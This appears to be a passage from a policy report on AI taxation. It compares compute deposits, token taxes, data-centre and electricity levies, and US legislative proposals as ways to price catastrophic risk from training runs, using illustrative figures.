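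A government could use compute to set a deposit and tests to decide the refund. The developer of the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model would pay 120 million dollars before training, as though the model were as dangerous as its compute suggested. If independent tests then found little dangerous capability, the developer would get back 100 million. A developer that refused to test would get nothing back, so avoiding tests would no longer save money. For small models that might still be dangerous, officials would need a minimum deposit that did not depend on compute.

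As with the haulage company's valve records, officials would have to add a fine to make cheating unprofitable. If inspectors caught one cheat in five, the fine would have to be at least 400 million dollars on top of repaying the refund. Inspectors could catch more cheats if they had access to the model's weights and training records and kept testing after release, when users often find abilities that the developer missed.

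## Compute, token and data-centre levies proposed in practice

Most of the AI taxes that politicians and researchers proposed in 2025 and 2026 are meant to raise money, help workers who lose their jobs, or make data centres pay for the strain they put on local power and water supplies, and have little to do with catastrophe.

### Six American proposals

According to Faivre and Cen, US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public investment fund. Senator Mark Kelly suggested an "AI Horizon Fund" that technology companies would pay into. Virginia's lawmakers approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use.

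Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, wanted to tax the tokens that models process. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reports that he would charge "a fraction of a cent" per unit of data, without specifying the fraction. Kelly said the companies' contribution might be a tax but would not describe the alternatives.

Two further proposals would raise taxes on data centres. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July 2026, and Senator Ron Wyden released a white paper in August. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson describe both in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*.

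| Proposal | What it would tax | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Shares in large AI companies, once | A public investment fund |
| Kelly | Technology companies, in a form not yet decided | Workers, infrastructure and the environment |
| Steyer | Tokens that large companies use | A public investment fund |
| Warner | AI data centres, by delaying their tax deductions | Energy use, land use and revenue |
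| Wyden | New data centres' deductions and operators' receipts | Communities and workers affected by data centres |
| Virginia | Electricity that data centres use | Local effects of data centres |

According to these accounts, none of the six proposed levies would charge a developer more for building a more dangerous model. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, say that lawmakers also worry about global security, but that worry has not affected what the lawmakers propose to tax.

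Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, propose a policy they call Pigouvian, but it addresses falling wages rather than disasters. It would tax automation when real wages fall and subsidise it when they rise. They reject a fixed tax because nobody knows whether AI will replace workers or make them more productive. Their rule can correct itself because governments can observe wages, but governments cannot observe the probability of a disaster in the same way.

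### Taxing chips or taxing their use

A government can tax the stock of compute, meaning chips and data centres, or the flow of services people buy from it. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, prefer to tax the flow while people remain the main consumers.

They start from the danger that AI will shrink the wages on which governments now rely for revenue. In their model, the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of national output, is

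labour's share ÷ (1 + ε × labour's share),

where labour's share is the part of national income that workers earn and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when a tax rises. If ε is 0.5, for illustration, the limit is 46 per cent of output when workers earn 60 per cent of income. It falls to under 10 per cent when they earn 10 per cent.

Korinek and Lockwood would replace the lost revenue mainly by taxing what people consume, including AI services. A tax on chips would discourage investment that makes the economy richer, so they would delay it until artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, uses much of the economy's output. A tax on human purchases would miss the output AGI uses. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax on AGI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 per cent.

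They note in a footnote that they leave out the use of taxes to correct externalities, including existential risk. Their case against taxing chips today therefore doesn't settle whether developers should pay for the danger they create. A tax on consumer AI services would not cover training runs, experiments or models that companies keep for their own use, which may create much of that danger.

### A token tax and its audits

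Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, describe how a token tax might work. The developer would add a percentage to the price of tokens and pass the money to the government. Like Korinek and Lockwood, they would exempt businesses that use AI to produce something else. Steyer would instead tax large corporate users and spare consumers.

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, an economist who leads the American Action Forum, told Bloomberg Government that officials would struggle to define a token. He is right about a per-token charge, because different models divide the same sentence differently, and some languages need more tokens than others. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids much of this problem, since a 10% tax on a $1 purchase is 10 cents regardless of how many tokens are billed.

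Officials still have to know that the bill is honest. Irwin and colleagues would give the job of checking to the cloud company whose chips run the model:

1. The cloud company tests the token count from outside, without seeing how the model works.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on average use.
3. If that fails too, auditors examine the inside of the system.

Earlier research on token counts was mostly about developers that overstate them to overcharge customers. Under the tax, a developer would also gain by reporting fewer tokens to the government than to its customers, but comparing the two records would expose this. The check is weaker when the developer owns the cloud company, because the combined company would be auditing itself. Irwin and colleagues would impose the same duties on it anyway. They leave open how to tax people who run a model on their own machines.

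The token tax has the wrong base for a charge on catastrophic risk. Someone who downloads a free model and removes its safeguards buys no tokens, so they pay no tax. If competition halves the price of tokens, the tax on each token also halves, even though the risk from a dangerous answer is unchanged.

### Electricity and data centres

Governments find it easier to charge for the local costs of data centres because they can measure those costs. Ohio's regulators require large data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of the electrical capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Without the rule, other customers might have to pay for power lines built for demand that never arrived. The charge is not a tax, but it is closer to a Pigouvian fee than most of the AI taxes because it assigns a cost to the company that creates it.

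In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) mention a 2024 proposal by Hebous and Vernon-Lin to charge data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for carbon emissions and air pollution. Bornstein and Bedi object that the rate would be the same for a data centre running on clean energy. They prefer tradable permits, so that efficient companies can profit by selling those they don't need. The permits are meant to cut emissions and help smaller developers compete, so they would not stop a very efficient company from building a very dangerous model.

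Warner's bill would have a smaller effect than a new tax of that kind. American companies can currently deduct the full cost of equipment at once, and the bill would make AI data centres spread the deduction over several years unless the building met a high environmental standard. An operator that buys 100 million dollars of servers and pays tax at 21 per cent saves 21 million dollars by deducting the whole cost immediately. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years saves the same total, but the delay reduces its value to about 19.1 million at 5 per cent interest. The change would therefore cost the operator about 2 per cent of the price of the servers.

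Lautz and colleagues estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion between 2027 and 2036, before allowing for its effect on the economy. Most of that is tax the government would have collected later anyway, and by 2034 the bill would be reducing yearly revenue.

Wyden's tax on operators' receipts would raise new revenue. He suggests a rate in the "low single digits". At 4 per cent, an operator that keeps 10 cents of every dollar as profit would lose 40 per cent of that profit, and one that keeps 2 cents would owe twice its profit. The burden therefore depends on an operator's margins rather than on the danger of the models it hosts.

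### Profits, shares and the risks of large models

Faivre and Cen address catastrophic, biological and misinformation risks from large models, and suggest that taxes on unusually high profits may suit these risks. Such a tax would fall on the companies that gain the most from building powerful systems, and officials wouldn't have to trace a harm to a particular company. They concede that it would not price particular harms at the margin. They also call thresholds based on compute or parameters brittle, because companies can reorganise their work to stay below them.

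Suppose a company already earns more than an ordinary profit and pays a 50 per cent tax on anything above that level. It is considering a training run that would add 400 million dollars to its profit. It would keep 200 million after tax, so it would go ahead whether the run's expected harm was zero or 1 billion dollars. A developer losing money would pay no tax, however dangerous its model was.

Faivre and Cen also consider lower taxes for companies whose systems do well on safety tests. This would reward safety, but they warn that companies may learn to pass the tests without reducing the risk. The size of the reward would also not match the risk. If passing halved a company's tax, the most profitable developer would gain the most, and it may not be the most dangerous one.

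Sanders's tax on shares has even less effect on a company's next decision, because the company pays it once. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a recurring tax with higher rates for the most profitable companies, but again to protect revenue. Bornstein and Bedi briefly suggest the proposal closest to a charge for danger, a form of assurance bond in which developers pay a deposit and get it back with interest if their model causes no safety problems for a set period.

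The difference in aims is clearest in how much each charge would add to the cost of one training run. The example here is the earlier run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on 20,000 chips for 174 days. It assumes that the developer rents the chips for $180 million, each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, and the run raises the chance of a trillion-dollar loss by 1 in 10,000. All these figures are illustrative.

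| Charge | Added cost of the run, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| One-off tax on shares | 0 |
| Token tax on consumers | 0 until the developer sells the model's answers |
| Delayed deductions | At most about 3 |
| 3 per cent of data-centre receipts | 5.4 |
| 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour | 6 |
| Compute levy of 1 dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP | 120 |
| Expected harm | 100 |

The electricity charge may be right for air pollution, but it would recover only 6 per cent of the expected harm from a disaster. The compute levy comes close to the expected harm only because of the rate chosen for this example. If the same run raised the probability of a disaster by 1 in a million, the levy would be 120 times too high.

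### Objections to taxing compute

Simon Johnson, who shared a Nobel prize in economics, called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation" in The Wall Street Journal's *What Is a ‘Compute Tax’ and Why Is the Idea Gaining Traction?* (2026). Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, agrees that the tax would slow automation but opposes it for that reason. Compute is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, so taxing it raises the cost of all of them. He relies on Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees's result that governments should tax final consumption and leave production untaxed.

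For example, a weather service might produce a forecast with 100 dollars of compute or 110 dollars of staff time. A 20 per cent tax raises the cost of the compute to 120 dollars, so the service uses staff instead. The forecast now costs society 10 dollars more, and the government collects no tax on it.

This argument is convincing if the compute harms nobody. If it did 20 dollars of harm to other people, its true cost would be 120 dollars and the switch would save 10 dollars. Even Korinek and Lockwood include taxes on harmful externalities among the standard lessons of their field. But weather forecasting probably adds nothing to the risk of catastrophe, so Albrecht's objection counts against a uniform levy on all compute. Exempting harmless uses would solve this problem, although he expects every exemption to attract lobbyists.

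Albrecht also suggests that the right tax might be negative. Companies that buy chips help manufacturers learn to make better ones, and people who use AI may discover uses that others can copy. If a dollar of compute did 5 cents of harm and brought 8 cents of such benefits, the best single policy would be a subsidy of 3 cents. He makes this argument tentatively, since the chipmaker Nvidia may keep most of the gains from learning, and he distrusts claims about both positive and negative externalities. The harm and the benefits may also come from different activities. A government could charge for dangerous training runs and subsidise useful research, whereas a subsidy for all compute would help fund the dangerous runs too.

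ITIF, a technology think tank, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that making AI more expensive would delay a recovery in productivity growth, especially among small firms. Official forecasters expect American productivity to grow by only 1.4 per cent a year until 2035, compared with more than 3 per cent in many years of the 1960s. ITIF also doubts that wages will fall fast enough to endanger tax revenue, because labour's share of income would have to drop by 5 percentage points in a single year. That is a strong argument against a compute tax meant to protect revenue. It doesn't address whether a training run endangers anyone, but an official who sets a fee for that danger should still count the growth the fee delays.

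Gordon and Patel, of the Tax Policy Center, argue that supporters of AI taxes have conflicting aims, to slow AI and to raise money, because a tax that greatly reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax. They expect the revenue to be small beside the national debt. A study they discuss finds that AI could reduce the American federal debt projected for three decades from now by 39 to 49 per cent of yearly output, depending on the scenario. The reduction is largest when AI replaces workers and the gains go to the owners of capital. Faster growth also reduces the debt, so a tax that slowed growth might cost the government money.

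A purely corrective fee avoids this conflict because it isn't meant to raise money. But a fall in revenue means the fee has worked only if developers are paying less because they have abandoned dangerous projects, not because their algorithms have become more efficient.

Even a levy that raises little money can be useful. Faivre and Cen want AI taxes to help pay for inspectors and tests, much as tobacco companies help fund their US regulator. In the 2026 budget year, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that studies advanced AI, was due to receive up to $10 million. The illustrative levy on a single training run would raise twelve times as much, but the money would reach inspectors only if the law reserved it for them. Congress can also pass tax laws by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other laws need more votes to overcome a Senate filibuster.

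Faivre and Cen also raise a moral objection. A company may treat a fee as permission to keep doing harm, which is most troubling when the harm is irreversible. Similarly, they think taxes may be unsuitable for violations of privacy and freedom from discrimination, because a price would imply that some violations are acceptable. That implication is reasonable for a chemical depot, since society accepts some risk in return for chemicals, but it is much harder to accept for a project that could kill everyone.

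### Who files and what officials measure

The law has to name a taxpayer, who owes the money, and a remitter, who sends it to the government. Under a token tax, the customer might owe the tax while the developer or cloud company sends it in, as a shop does with sales tax. Under an electricity tax, the data-centre operator would probably do both, then try to recover the cost by charging developers more. The tax can still discourage a harmful activity if the higher price reaches whoever decides to carry it out.

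Companies that own their data centres are harder to tax. A developer that rents chips for 180 million dollars to train a model would owe 5.4 million under a 3 per cent tax on the rental. A developer that trained the same model on its own chips might pay nothing, because there would be no sale to tax. Faivre and Cen suggest covering internal use as well, with a charge per unit instead of a percentage of the price. The training run in this example uses about 83.5 million chip-hours, so a charge of 6.5 cents per chip-hour would raise about the same amount from either developer.

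A charge per chip-hour would tax the same training run half as much if it used chips that were twice as fast. Officials could set a different rate for each type of chip or charge per computing operation, but they would then need records from inside the data centre. Electricity is easier to meter, but if the law covered only power from a utility, an operator could avoid the tax by generating its own.

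Officials may also have to separate AI from other computing. Warner's bill would apply to data centres that use at least 20 per cent of their capacity for AI, but Lautz and colleagues complain that it does not explain how to calculate that share. The result could differ a good deal depending on whether capacity is measured by floor space, electricity or hours of use. An owner near the threshold could also add ordinary servers to get below 20 per cent without removing any AI chips. Faivre and Cen suggest relying on a company's own advertising, so that a firm that sells a product as AI pays tax on all its data centres. This might curb exaggerated marketing, but it would miss a developer that built a dangerous model in secret and advertised nothing as AI.

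### When compute moves abroad

A company can train a model in one country and sell it in another, so training is easy to move. ITIF reports that AI firms are already looking at Brazil and Mexico as American officials resist new data centres. Neither Warner's nor Wyden's proposal covers data centres outside the United States. A token tax is harder to escape, because each government collects it where the customer is, but it does not cover training. A tax on advanced chips that included exports would also reach data centres abroad, as long as buyers could not get equally good chips elsewhere.

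If a harm would affect the whole world, moving the activity doesn't reduce it. Suppose each unit of an activity does 1 million dollars of expected harm wherever it takes place. A slightly higher fee drives four units out of a country, and three of them reappear abroad. The world then avoids the harm from only one. Each unit that leaves costs about as much as the fee, either in lost value or in the expense of moving. The best fee for a country acting alone is therefore

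fee = harm per unit × (1 − share that moves abroad),

or 250,000 dollars here. If weaker safety rules made the units abroad half as dangerous again, the three would do 4.5 million dollars of harm, more than the 4 million that all four did at home, and the fee would make the world less safe.

Governments may also have a reason to regulate too little, as Jensen and colleagues point out, in order to outcompete their rivals for the industry. For example, two countries might each host one training run that is worth $60 million to its host and does $100 million of expected harm, split equally between the two countries. With no fees, each country would gain $60 million and suffer $100 million of harm, a net loss of $40 million. If both charged $100 million per run, neither run would happen and neither country would lose anything.

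But if only one of them charges the fee, its run moves to the other. The country with the fee then gets no income and still suffers $100 million of harm, while its rival gains $20 million. Each country does better without a fee whatever the other decides, so they need an agreement that lets each verify the other is charging it. Windfall Trust would build its profit tax on an existing international plan for a minimum rate. Governments could set a minimum fee for dangerous training in the same way, but a third country could undermine it by staying out.

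Even a levy that every country charged might not reduce the danger from a race between developers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in their model. But whether it raises or lowers the chance that AGI proves catastrophic once it arrives depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. A levy that left every firm with less compute would therefore delay AGI, but in some markets it would also make AGI more likely to prove catastrophic when it came.
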